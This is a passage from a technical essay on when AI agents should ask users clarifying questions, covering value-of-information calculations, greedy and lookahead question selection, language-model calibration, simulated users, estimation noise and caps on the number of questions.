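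Whitmeyer finds that if the agent instead gets the least useful information of each amount, the value starts at zero for almost any initial belief. An agent can't choose how its users will answer, so it will usually fall between these extremes. The initial zero depends on which questions the agent can ask, and better questions can remove it.

### When choosing one question at a time works

A greedy agent asks whichever question has the highest value at the moment, without planning further ahead. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a condition under which this is nearly as good as the best possible plan. Write Δ(q | ψ) for the expected benefit of question q after a set of answers ψ. The condition, adaptive submodularity, is that

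$$\Delta(q \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(q \mid \psi')$$

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and possibly more. In other words, getting more answers never makes a remaining question more valuable. The two Sams violate the condition, because the value of the question about Patel rises from 0 to 5 once the agent knows where Lee is. The list of sixteen violates it too.

If the condition holds and no question has a negative expected benefit, a greedy agent with k questions gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benefit of the best plan with k questions. At any stage, asking all the questions in the best plan would close the gap between that plan and the greedy agent. None of these questions will be worth more later than it is now, so at least one must now be worth at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy agent picks a question at least as good. Each question therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k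 of the gap, and after k questions at most 1/e of it remains. If the greedy agent can ask twice as many questions as the best plan, the guarantee rises to 86%. If it asks only k questions and each is only guaranteed to be half as valuable as the best one available, the guarantee falls to 39%.

The same condition prevents the strict-improvement rule from stopping too soon. If no question is worth asking now, none will become worth asking later, so a longer plan can't be worthwhile either. The condition also saves computation. A question's old value is an upper limit on its new one, so the agent can skip recalculating questions whose old values are already too low. In two sensor-selection problems, skipping them made Golovin and Krause's algorithm about 4 to 40 times faster.

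Value of information is often not adaptively submodular. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) points out that adaptive submodularity can fail when the utility involves a maximum, as it does when an agent picks its best action after each answer.

Golovin and colleagues show how badly greedy choice can do when questions are useful only together. In a version of their example, an agent has to identify a recipient among sixteen colleagues. A checklist of four boxes identifies the recipient, but the agent doesn't know whether a tick means yes or no. Learning only what a tick means, or only whether one box is ticked, reveals nothing about the recipient, but all five answers together identify the person. A greedy agent that has to continue until it is certain assigns value only to questions like "Is it for Ana?", so it tries the names one by one and needs about eight questions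 on average. With 1,024 colleagues it needs about 512, although eleven would be enough.

Golovin and Krause prove that, without adaptive submodularity, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best plan's, given a standard assumption about computational complexity. Greedy choice can still perform well without that guarantee. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) reports that it works well on a variety of sequential problems, many of which lack the property.

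An agent can still choose questions greedily if it maximises something other than the value of information. Golovin and colleagues' algorithm, EC², draws a line between every two possibilities that require different actions, and weights it by the product of their probabilities. An answer removes a line if it rules out the possibility at either end, and the agent asks the question it expects to remove the most weight. For the two Sams there are four lines. An answer about Lee removes three of them, and an answer about Patel then removes the last. The gains are 3 and 1, whereas the values of information were 0 and 5, so the agent has a reason to ask the first question.

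EC² needs at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions on average as the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely possibility. For the two Sams, that factor is about 3.8, so the guarantee is loose. In experiments to distinguish theories of how people make financial decisions, a faster approximation of EC² typically did better than choosing questions by information gain or one-step value of information.

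The score has its own weaknesses as an ask gate. If the possibilities also include the colour of the report's cover, asking about the colour removes as much weight as asking about Lee, so the designer has to leave such details out. The algorithm also keeps asking until the right action is certain, however much the questions burden the user. If answers are unreliable, that may never happen, so *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) develops a different score that allows for errors.

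### Planning several questions ahead

An agent can also keep its utilities and value a bundle of questions as if it were one question with many possible answers. It finds the best action for each combination of answers, averages the values of those actions, and subtracts both the value of acting now and the cost of the whole bundle. For the two Sams, this gives the correct net value of 3.

The work grows quickly when the agent considers questions together. Ten yes/no questions have 20 possible answers to consider one at a time. Their 45 pairs have 180 combinations of answers, and all 1,023 possible bundles have 59,048. Checking only pairs isn't always enough. With sixteen colleagues, two questions raise the expected utility from 0.625 to 2.5, a gain slightly too small to justify asking them. The agent has to consider three questions at once to find a bundle worth asking.

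A bundle also commits the agent to asking every question in it. With the salary data, asking both people has a net value of 9.6 − 2 = 7.6, while asking the second only if the first answers "Patel" has a net value of about 8.3. But a single message with two questions interrupts the user only once, so its cost may be lower than that of two separate messages.

A lookahead tree allows for stopping early. Let V(b) be the value of acting now with belief b, and W_d(b) the value of being able to ask up to d more questions, with W₀ = V. Then

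$$W_d(b) = \max\Big\{V(b),\; \max_q \Big[-c + \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, W_{d-1}(b_y)\Big]\Big\}.$$

One-step lookahead is the case d = 1. For the two Sams with d = 2, the agent works backwards. After either answer about Lee, acting is worth 5 and asking about Patel is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Asking about Lee is therefore worth 9 − 1 = 8. Acting now is worth 5, so the agent asks.

With ten yes/no questions to choose from at each step, a tree has 20 end points at a depth of one, 400 at two and 8,000 at three. If a language model has to estimate the probabilities at each point, a full tree soon becomes impractical.

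Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method from 2024, brought this kind of planning to language models. Chopra and Shah (2025), in *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations*, explain that it rewards questions for their information gain and passes the rewards of later questions back to earlier ones. Their own system uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples parts of the tree instead of building all of it. It repeats four steps:

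1. Choose a question that has scored well so far or that the search has rarely tried.
2. If the tree stops there, have a language model propose further questions and sort the remaining possibilities into those that would give "yes" and those that would give "no".
3. Follow a random path a few questions deeper to estimate how much information it would gain.
4. Add the result to the score of every question on the path.

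The agent then asks the question with the highest expected reward. The system reuses the tree for later users and gives a bonus to questions that led to the right answer for people with similar problems.

Chopra and Shah tested their system on medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting, with a language model playing the user. They report that it improved success rates by an average of 12% over the previous state of the art, with about a tenth as many calls to the language model for planning. The 12% doesn't show how much looking ahead contributed, because they didn't compare the system with a greedy agent, and it also learned from earlier conversations.

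Looking ahead may add little in tasks of this kind. Golovin and colleagues note that greedily choosing questions by information gain is provably near-optimal when each possibility fixes the answer to every question and the aim is to identify the right possibility. Chopra and Shah give an example with four possible illnesses: flu, pneumonia, enteritis and asthma. Asking about difficulty breathing leaves two illnesses whatever the answer, and one more question can separate them, so planning further ahead could not improve on the greedy choice. Grand and colleagues' Battleship program also did well, although it considers only the next shot when it decides whether to ask.

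The search wouldn't automatically solve the problem of the two Sams either. It sorts each possibility under "yes" or "no", but "they are in the same office" fits both answers to "Will Lee be in London?" The designer would have to list the four combinations of offices as separate possibilities.

Planning ahead takes extra computation, so an agent can reserve it for cases where no single question is worth its cost and a lot is still at stake. No question or set of questions can be worth more than the expected value of perfect information. If that value is below the cost of one question, as with the cover colour, the agent can act without searching further. For the two Sams it is 5, so a pair of questions that one-step lookahead would miss could still be worth asking.

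## How errors in the estimates cause too many or too few questions

The calculations so far used known numbers, such as a probability of 0.8 that the user means Sam Lee. A real agent has to estimate these numbers by prompting a language model, and the estimates can be too high or too low. Even if the errors average zero, they lead the agent to ask too many questions when it picks the question with the highest estimated value from several candidates.

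### Four ways to estimate a belief

The simplest way to estimate the probabilities is to have the model state them. Dong and colleagues give the model a list of things the user may want and prompt it to write a probability for each.

Another way to measure a language model's confidence uses the probabilities it computes for its next word. The model proposes an answer and then labels it "true" or "false". The probability it gives to "true" serves as its confidence.

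The third way is sampling, in which the agent puts the same request to the model 20 times, groups the replies that mean the same thing and counts them. If 16 of the 20 send the report to Lee, the estimated probability for Lee is 0.8. The estimate moves in steps of 0.05, so it can't show whether the agent has reached the threshold of 0.99 for the salary data. Sampling can also miss a possibility. If the model would choose Patel 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 replies names him, and the agent then acts as if there were no doubt.

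REVOIR, the agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, uses a language model to propose five readings of the request. A second prompt scores each reading from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the agent divides each score by the total to get a probability. Its designers chose scores over the model's internal probabilities because typos and text length can distort those probabilities.

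Scores can also distort a belief. Suppose the model gives Lee a 10 and each of four far-fetched readings a 1 instead of a 0. Lee's probability is then 10/14, or 0.71, and the agent asks about the routine report even though the 1s don't reflect any real doubt.

Duplicate readings can cause too few or too many questions. Suppose the five readings are Patel and four descriptions of Lee. If each description of Lee scores 8 and Patel scores 2, Lee's combined probability is 32/34, or 0.94. That is above the routine report's threshold of 0.90, so the agent acts when it should ask. If the agent instead divides Lee's 0.8 among the four descriptions, all five readings have a probability of 0.2. The entropy rises from 0.72 to 2.32 bits, and an agent with an entropy gate or a confidence threshold may ask unnecessarily. The value of information stays at 2, because sending to Lee is right under all four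 descriptions. REVOIR prompts the model to merge readings that the same answer would satisfy, which should reduce both errors.

### Possibilities missing from the list

None of these methods can give weight to a reading that the model never generates. Suppose the user has a third colleague, Sam Ortiz, who joined last week. The right probabilities are 0.70 for Lee, 0.05 for Patel and 0.25 for Ortiz, but the agent lists only Lee and Patel. It rescales their probabilities to 0.93 and 0.07 and calculates that acting loses 0.67 on average, when the real average loss is 3. Because 0.67 is less than the loss from asking, the agent acts without asking.

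When an agent overlooks a possibility, the remaining ones usually look more certain, so it asks too few questions. This may not happen if the overlooked possibility is the most likely one. For example, if the user mentions Sam and the agent overlooks Sam Ortiz, the most likely match, Sam Lee and Sam Patel might look equally probable. The agent would then ask which Sam the user meant and find out about Ortiz.

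One remedy is to reserve some probability for "someone else", much as the robot system KnowNo adds the option "not listed here" to its list. If the agent reserves at least 0.1, acting on the routine report loses at least 1 on average. But the right amount to reserve depends on how often the list is incomplete, which the agent can't learn from the list.

Models also tend to underestimate how many facts they lack. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems with a known number of missing facts needed to determine the answer. The models detected that they needed more information, but not how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, their estimates were too low about four times as often as too high. They also often stopped asking questions before they had enough information to determine the answer.

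The models solved the logic problems once they had all the missing facts, so weak reasoning doesn't explain their failures. Telling them how many facts were missing improved their choice of questions only slightly. An agent that misjudges how many facts are missing can ask too few questions even if it correctly values every fact it has thought of.

### Overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. An overconfident model is right less often than its probabilities imply.

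Suppose a model gives Lee a probability of 0.95 when the right figure is 0.8. For the routine report, the agent acts without asking and loses 2 on average, when asking would have lost it only 1. An underconfident model might give 0.8 when the right figure is 0.95, and the agent would then ask a question, losing 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.5.

Skipping a needed question can do more harm than asking a needless one, because the loss from skipping it grows with the stakes and isn't limited to the burden of a question. If the model assigns the salary data a probability of 0.995 when the correct probability is 0.8, the agent accepts an average loss of 20 to avoid a loss of 1 from asking.

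Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, measured calibration over the course of a conversation. In one game, the model guesses a secret city after each new clue, such as the continent or the climate. The researchers tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which named the right city in only 13% to 19% of turns. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, as a range over the four models.

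| Source of the confidence figure | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model states a number | 49–75 |
| The model reasons step by step, then states a number | 65–72 |
| Probability of the label "true" | 38–80 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 38–69 |
| Probability that the clues are sufficient | 5–35 |

Gaps this large must come mostly from overconfidence, because a model that is rarely right can't underestimate its accuracy by much. The models tested date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for newer models.

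The last row comes from a prompt the researchers designed. It asks the model whether the clues are enough to make its guess the only correct answer, rather than whether the guess is correct. A model given only the clues "Asia" and "inland" may be confident in its guess and still recognize that many other cities fit. Agreement among samples usually did better than this prompt on quiz questions that had a single right answer from the start.

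A designer also shouldn't use the sufficiency figure as the probability of being right without checking it first. In the request about Sam, nothing rules out Patel, so the figure should be close to zero even though Lee has a probability of 0.8. An agent that put this figure straight into the threshold formula would ask about almost everything.

Confidence can also rise just because the conversation gets longer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues replaced some clues with an empty exchange, such as asking "Is this a valid hint?" and hearing "Yes." For the smaller Llama model, the probability of the label "true" rose from 74% to 85% after the empty exchange, slightly more than after a real clue. The sufficiency figure usually tracked the information in the clues better. For the larger Llama model, it fell from 14% to 3% after an empty exchange and rose to 28% after a real clue.

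If a correct delivery is worth 10, a rise of almost 12 percentage points makes an empty question look worth about 1.2, the same error as with the earlier question about a PDF. After asking the empty question, the agent is overconfident and may skip a question it needs.

Changing the form of the conversation can have the opposite effect. Replacing the dialogue with a short summary of the same clues barely changed accuracy, but it lowered the smaller Qwen model's sufficiency figure from 63% to 13% in a game of Twenty Questions. An agent that summarises its history to save space could ask again about things it had already settled.

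Users can also mislead a model. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer factual questions, then tried to persuade it to change its answers. On three sets of questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened by 10 to 20 percentage points, towards overconfidence. The model switched from a right answer to a wrong one far more often than the reverse. In about a quarter of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had abandoned a correct answer. If a model accepts a mistaken remark like "Didn't we say Patel?" and becomes more confident, it has no reason to ask a follow-up question.

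They also trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal state at each turn. On one set of questions, this cut the gap after the user's pushback from 26 points to 2. The method needs access to the model's internals and conversations with known answers, which a designer renting another company's model may not have.

Calibration can also vary by subject. Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing patients.

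### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

Another problem with leaving the decision to the model is that it may detect an ambiguity and still not ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) compares models' responses when they are prompted to judge whether a question is ambiguous with their responses when they are simply asked to answer it. The models often identified the ambiguity when judging the question but rarely asked for clarification when answering it. This result favours using a separate prompt to get the model's belief and letting a rule decide whether to ask.

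Giving the models retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. An agent that searches the user's mail before it replies might therefore stop asking "Which Sam?" even if the search found nothing about either Sam.

A model's uncertainty is also a poor guide to when people would ask. In the drawing game that Testoni and Fernández studied, it predicted when the human players asked questions only slightly better than chance (average precision of 0.188, against 0.142 for random guessing).

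### Doubts the user can't settle

An agent can be uncertain because the request is ambiguous or because the agent lacks knowledge. Suppose the user asks when the company's Leeds office opened, and the agent's 20 sampled answers name seven different years. The company has only one office in Leeds, so asking "Which office do you mean?" would not help, and the agent should look up the date instead. An agent that treats all disagreement among its samples as ambiguity in the request will ask too many questions.

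*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tests a method for identifying why a model is uncertain. The method sorts uncertain questions into those that are ambiguous, those that exceed the model's knowledge, and those with both problems. To check the labels, the researchers rewrote each question more clearly, sampled new answers and measured the uncertainty again. Uncertainty fell most for questions labelled ambiguous and least for those labelled as exceeding the model's knowledge, which is consistent with the labels.

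For Llama 3 8B, clarifying the ambiguous questions reduced their average uncertainty from 1.87 to 1.18, so almost two-thirds of it remained even though the wording was now clear. An agent that asks whenever the remaining entropy is above a threshold can therefore get stuck in the loop described earlier, even when the user answers clearly.

Sometimes the agent is unsure what the user wants, but the user has no preference or doesn't want to think about it. The formula for the value of information can account for this if the agent includes "I don't know" among the possible replies. This reply is easy to leave out because an agent that simulates replies typically gives a language model a complete intention and prompts it to answer as a user with that intention would, so the simulated user always knows what they want.

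*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tests how much an error in the agent's model of the user matters. The simulated user had a 20% chance of brushing off each clarifying question with a reply like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's model of the user didn't allow for such replies. When the conversation ended with the agent's answer, REVOIR still gave the most correct answers of the methods tested, with both Llama models. Further tests with the smaller model, in which users brushed off up to 90% of questions, showed the same pattern.

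In the earlier example of a user who is sometimes unsure, asking was still worthwhile when 20% of replies were useless. Asking "Which Sam?" stops being worthwhile only when more than half of them are useless. However, the experiment measured the correctness of the final answer, which doesn't fall when the agent wastes the user's time. It shows that the questions users brushed off did little harm to the answers, but it doesn't show whether those questions were worth asking.

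### Simulated users who answer too well

REVOIR considers five questions at a time and simulates one reply to each question under each of its five hypotheses. After each of these 25 replies, the agent has to update its belief and work out a new answer for the user. If the simulated replies are better than real ones, every question looks more valuable than it is. For example, if replies to "Which Sam?" are right only 85% of the time, an agent that assumes perfect replies will calculate a net value of +1 when the true figure is −0.5, and will ask a question it should skip.

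Simulated users seem to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares them with real people in customer-service conversations. One simulator included nearly twice as many identifiers per turn as people did. Agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to volunteer all the relevant information at the start and to put up with the agent's errors.

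Testing an ask gate on such simulators can bias the results in either direction. Replies that are too informative make asking look more useful than it is. But if simulated users supply the missing details unprompted, the agent rarely needs to ask, and a gate that asks too little may still pass the test.

Simulated users are also too patient. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), they do not reproduce the declining willingness of real customers who lose interest. A designer who watches simulated users answer a tenth question as readily as the first may set too low a penalty for asking.

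The choice of simulator affects the estimates. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares people's next messages in real conversations with those a simulated user would write. Real people push back more or less depending on whether the assistant has challenged or endorsed their position. The main GPT simulator varied far less and tended to repeat its request, while another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real behaviour. Showing the simulator examples of real replies didn't help, but a prompt that limited its knowledge did. Limiting knowledge might also produce simulated users who don't always know the answer to a clarifying question, although the study didn't test that.

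Simulated users may also be better than people at noticing mistakes, which makes acting first look safer than it is. In a small check of REVOIR's simulator, nine people read conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Most of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A real user might have accepted such an answer without noticing the error. An agent that relies on users to correct it would then ask too few questions.

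### The best-looking of several questions

Each of the errors described so far pushes estimates in one direction. Random errors also cause problems, even though they make a question look too valuable as often as they make it look not valuable enough. The agent picks the question with the highest estimate, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006) analyzed this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a manager who picks that project should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. In a 2007 correction to some of their other simulated figures, they confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values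 move further apart, because the project with the highest estimate is then more often the best one.

The following numbers illustrate the same effect for an ask gate. They are assumptions, not measurements of any agent. Suppose the agent has five candidate questions, each with a true net value of −0.5, and estimates each value with an independent normal error that has a standard deviation of 1. It should act without asking. A single question looks positive if its error is above 0.5, which has a probability of 31%. The probability that at least one of the five looks positive is

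$$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 0.84.$$

So the agent asks a worthless question 84% of the time, even though it follows the strict-improvement rule. If it has five such questions to choose from at every turn, and its estimates have new errors each time, it asks about 5.3 questions on average before it stops (0.84 / 0.16). Each question adds a loss of 0.5, so the total is about 2.7, which is more than the average loss of 2 from sending the routine report to Lee without asking.

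The over-asking gets worse as the agent considers more questions. With ten worthless candidates, at least one has a positive estimated value 97.5% of the time, and the agent asks 39 questions on average. If the errors stayed the same from turn to turn and the agent crossed off each question after asking it, the five candidates would produce only about 1.5 questions. Asking so many questions therefore depends on the agent making fresh estimates each turn, as REVOIR does when it rescores its hypotheses after every message. A cap on the number of questions limits the over-asking but doesn't correct the estimates.

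One remedy is to require a margin, so that the agent asks only when the best estimate is above 1.5. It then asks one of the five worthless questions just 11% of the time. But the margin also makes the agent skip good questions. If it has a single candidate question with a true net value of +1, it asks that question 31% of the time, compared with 84% when any positive estimate is enough.

The table compares several rules under the same assumptions. Better estimates make the trade-off between asking too many and too few questions less severe. For example, averaging four independent estimates of a question's value halves the standard deviation of the error.

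| Rule | Asks one of five worthless questions | Average number of worthless questions | Asks a single question worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate each, above 0 | 84% | 5.3 | 84% |
| One estimate each, above 1.5 | 11% | 0.1 | 31% |
| Average of four estimates, above 0 | 58% | 1.4 | 98% |
| Average of four estimates, above 0.5 | 11% | 0.1 | 84% |
| Pick the best, then estimate it again, above 0 | 31% | 0.4 | 84% |

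The fourth rule blocks as many worthless questions as the margin of 1.5 and lets through far more good ones, but it takes four times as much computation. The last rule needs only one extra estimate. The agent uses the first five estimates to pick a question, then uses only the new one to decide whether to ask it. Since the new estimate played no part in the selection, it is as likely to be too low as too high.

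To choose a margin, a designer needs to know how much questions really differ in value. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. Suppose the true net values of candidate questions are normally distributed with a mean of m and a standard deviation of τ, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ. After seeing an estimate e, the agent should expect the question's net value to be

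$$\frac{\tau^2 e + \sigma^2 m}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

When m is negative, this is above zero only if e is above −mσ²/τ². With m = −0.5 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the margin is 0.5. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors raises the margin to 2. In the example with five worthless questions, the true values don't vary, so τ is zero and no estimate is high enough to justify asking.

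Noisy estimates can also favour asking when a method compares several questions but only one answer. In its question-answering experiments, REVOIR picks the best of five questions but drafts only one answer to give if it acts now. When the estimates are noisy, picking the best question inflates the estimated value of asking but not that of acting. Drafting several answers and picking the best would inflate both, though not necessarily by the same amount.

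Averaging estimates or making a second one does not correct an error that recurs every time. If the model has never heard of Sam Ortiz, or always imagines a user who knows the answer, four estimates will be wrong in the same way as one. A margin can offset a constant overestimate of a question's value, but if the model is overconfident and undervalues the question, the margin makes it ask even fewer questions. To find such errors, a designer has to compare the estimates with what real users meant and how they replied.

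## Limits on the number of questions

An agent with noisy estimates of a question's value may keep asking worthless questions. A cap on the number of questions can stop this, but it can also block questions that the agent needs to ask.

### What a limit can count

A cap per conversation lets the agent ask any number of questions up to the cap, including none. A fixed number requires the agent to ask exactly that many, and researchers mostly use it as a baseline. A shared budget, such as 20 questions per 100 requests, lets the agent ask three questions about one request and none about the next.

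A designer can also limit the number of words. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical record-keeping, limited questions to 20 words and answers to five. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* can exceed its word budgets but incurs a rising penalty.

A model can easily evade a limit on messages by putting several questions in one, as in "Which Sam, which version and by when?" Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, train a coding model under a budget that counts each question separately, so the model gains nothing by bundling them. Counting questions makes sense if the burden on the user is working out the answers, but a limit on messages is closer to what the user cares about if the burden is mostly the interruption.

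The designer also has to decide what the system does when it reaches the limit. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that asks a patient questions until the probability of one disease reaches a threshold. If it uses up its questions first, it gives no diagnosis. It also has to ask a minimum number of questions, because its early probabilities mostly reflect how common each disease is.

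Whether an agent that has reached its question limit should guess or decline depends on the stakes. Suppose it is still 80% sure that the user means Sam Lee, and that a correct delivery is worth 10 and leaving the report unsent is worth 0. If the report is routine and a wrong delivery is also worth 0, sending it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the agent should guess. If the report contains salary data and a wrong delivery is worth −90, sending it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so the agent should leave it unsent.

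### What a cap adds to a value test

A cap limits the loss when the estimates are wrong. In the earlier example of noisy estimates, an agent with five worthless questions to choose from at every turn lost 2.7 on average, and an agent with ten lost 19.5. A cap of three questions reduces these average losses to 1.1 and 1.4. The agent loses 0.5 per question, so with the cap it can lose at most 1.5, however bad the estimates are.

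This protection also works against consistent errors, such as always imagining a user who knows the answer. But an agent whose questions are all worthless will still usually ask two or three.

A shared budget also means that asking about one request leaves fewer questions for the others. The table lists five questions from earlier examples, each with a cost of 1.

| Question | Value of information |
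|---|---|
| Which Sam? (salary data, agent 95% sure) | 5 |
| Which Sam? (routine report, agent 80% sure) | 2 |
| Which Sam? (the same, but the user may not know) | 1.6 |
| Which Sam? (routine report, agent 95% sure) | 0.5 |
| Which cover colour? | 0.05 |

Under the strict-improvement rule, the agent asks the top three questions. If it has a budget of two questions for all five requests, it should drop the one worth 1.6. It would make the same choices with no budget and a question cost of, say, 1.8. The budget therefore has the same effect as adding between 0.6 and 1 to the cost of each question. Economists call this added amount a shadow price.

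A budget of four questions adds nothing to the penalty for asking, and the agent should leave the fourth question unused. If the designer treats the budget as a target, the agent will use that question to get an answer worth 0.5, when the penalty for asking is 1. Under a cap of one question per conversation, requests don't share a budget, so skipping the question about the cover colour doesn't free one for the salary data.

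An agent usually has to decide about one request before it sees the next, so it needs to know the price in advance. Rajput and Vogelstein's training method finds one by trial and error. After each batch of practice tasks, it adjusts the price λ by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + 0.1\,(\bar{q} - d)\big),$$

where q̄ is the average number of questions per task in the batch and d is the budget. (The method also sets a maximum price.) If the budget is 0.5 and the model asks 0.9 questions per task, the price rises by 0.04, which makes asking less attractive in the next round of training. With budgets above one question per task, the price stayed near zero and accuracy stopped rising.

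The budget limits the average number of questions per task, so the model can ask two questions about a vague task and none about a clear one. A separate limit caps each conversation at six turns. Rajput and Vogelstein enforce the budget only during training, so a designer has to check that the finished model stays within it.

### What a cap can cost

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, which limits what an agent can learn before it reaches a cap. Suppose the report could be for any of 100 equally likely colleagues. After k yes/no questions, the agent has received one of at most 2^k sequences of answers. It picks one colleague for each sequence, so it can pick at most 2^k different colleagues in total. With N equally likely possibilities, the chance that it picks the right one is therefore

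$$P(\text{correct}) \le \frac{2^k}{N}.$$

With five yes-or-no questions, an agent has at most a 32% chance of identifying the right one of 100 equally likely possibilities. A sixth question raises the maximum to 64%. Certainty takes seven, since 2⁷ = 128 is the first power of two that is at least 100. These limits hold however good the questions are, even if the agent chooses each one based on the previous answers.

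The cap can make it better to ask no questions at all. If a correct delivery is worth 10 and each question subtracts 1, guessing at once is worth 0.1. An agent with no cap can identify the colleague with 6.72 questions on average, because 28 of the 100 need only six, and it ends up with 10 − 6.72 = 3.28. With a cap of five, no plan for asking yes/no questions beats guessing at once. An agent that plans without considering the cap, starts halving the list and has to stop after five questions gets 3.2 − 5 = −1.8, because it has used up the user's patience and will still probably send the report to the wrong person.

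The agent should therefore account for the cap before it asks its first question. The lookahead tree from earlier can do this if the designer sets its depth to the number of questions left under the cap.

Fewer questions are needed when each has more possible answers. For example, three questions with five options each can distinguish 5³ = 125 colleagues. Unreliable answers increase the number of questions needed. If 10% of yes/no answers are wrong, each provides at most 0.53 bits, as in the Battleship game, so five answers provide at most 2.7 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify one colleague in 100.

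A cap also lowers accuracy less when the agent believes some possibilities are likelier than others. The chance of being right after k questions is at most the combined probability of the 2^k likeliest possibilities. If 32 of the 100 colleagues account for 95% of the probability, a cap of five questions lowers the agent's accuracy by at most five percentage points compared with certainty.

A cap on the number of questions doesn't control when the agent asks them. Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information at different points in a task and measured how often the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. On one set of tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, the success rate was 0.78 when the information came 10% of the way through, 0.50 at 30% and 0.39 at 70%. Without the information, it was 0.40. An agent allowed one question can therefore stay within the cap and still gain nothing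 if it asks late in such a task.

### Choosing which requests to clarify

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tested how well language models select which requests to clarify when they can clarify only 10%, 20% or 30% of a set. The system gave each request an uncertainty score and clarified those with the highest scores. The tasks were answering questions, translating from English to French, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

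The researchers wanted to test only how well a system chose which requests to clarify, so they supplied the clarifications. They gave GPT-3.5 the possible meanings of each ambiguous request, and it wrote a question and the answer that matched the intended meaning. A system that picked the right requests therefore couldn't fail because of a badly worded question.

Zhang and Choi compared several ways to score uncertainty. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Another, Self-Ask, prompts the model to output whether a follow-up question is needed. Their own method, Intent-Sim, has the model write a clarifying question and simulate ten replies, then groups the replies by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups.

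The table shows each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from clarifying every request, for some of the combinations tested. Picking requests at random would achieve 10%, 20% and 30% on average.

| Model and task | Scoring method | 10% clarified | 20% clarified | 30% clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, questions | Intent-Sim | 17% | 29% | 49% |
| GPT-3, questions | Answer probability | 14% | 25% | 35% |
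| GPT-3, translation | Intent-Sim | 13% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-3, translation | Self-Ask | 13% | 25% | 37% |
| Llama 2 7B, sentence pairs | Intent-Sim | 24% | 24% | 15% |
| Llama 2 7B, sentence pairs | Answer probability | 1% | −7% | −11% |

In the best case, the system got about half the benefit from 30% of the questions. Elsewhere, the scores were often little better than chance. In the last row, the system would have done better to ask nothing, because the clarifications it chose led the model to wrong answers more often than to right ones. In four of the six combinations of model and task, Intent-Sim was the best overall at picking out the requests that clarification would improve, but no scoring method was best throughout.

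These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The test also let the system score all the requests before choosing which ones to ask about. A working assistant receives requests one at a time and would have to set a cut-off in advance, which is the same problem as deciding how much a question must be expected to help before it is worth asking.

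### Raising the cap

Cohen and colleagues at Amazon tested caps of zero, one, three and five questions per request. Their system drafts a document from the transcript of a medical visit, then asks the clinician questions one at a time and updates the draft after each answer. It can stop before reaching the cap. They tested it on writing clinical notes, assigning standard diagnosis codes and listing the doctor's orders, such as medications and lab tests.

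The notes and codes in the table come from 3,000 real primary-care visits, and the orders come from 100 public test conversations. The note score is the percentage of facts in a reference note that the draft includes. The other scores, also out of 100, combine how many of the system's entries are correct with how many of the correct entries it finds.

| Task | No questions | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
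|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| Diagnosis codes | 31.4 | 38.7 | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| Orders, original transcripts | 70.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Orders, transcripts made vague | 54.9 | 60.7 | 67.6 | 69.1 |

The right cap depends on the task. Raising it from one question to three adds 4.3 points for the codes but only 0.5 for the notes. Questions slightly lower the score for orders if the transcript already contains the details. When the researchers replaced some of those details with phrases like "same as last time", the score fell, and five questions recovered almost all of the loss.

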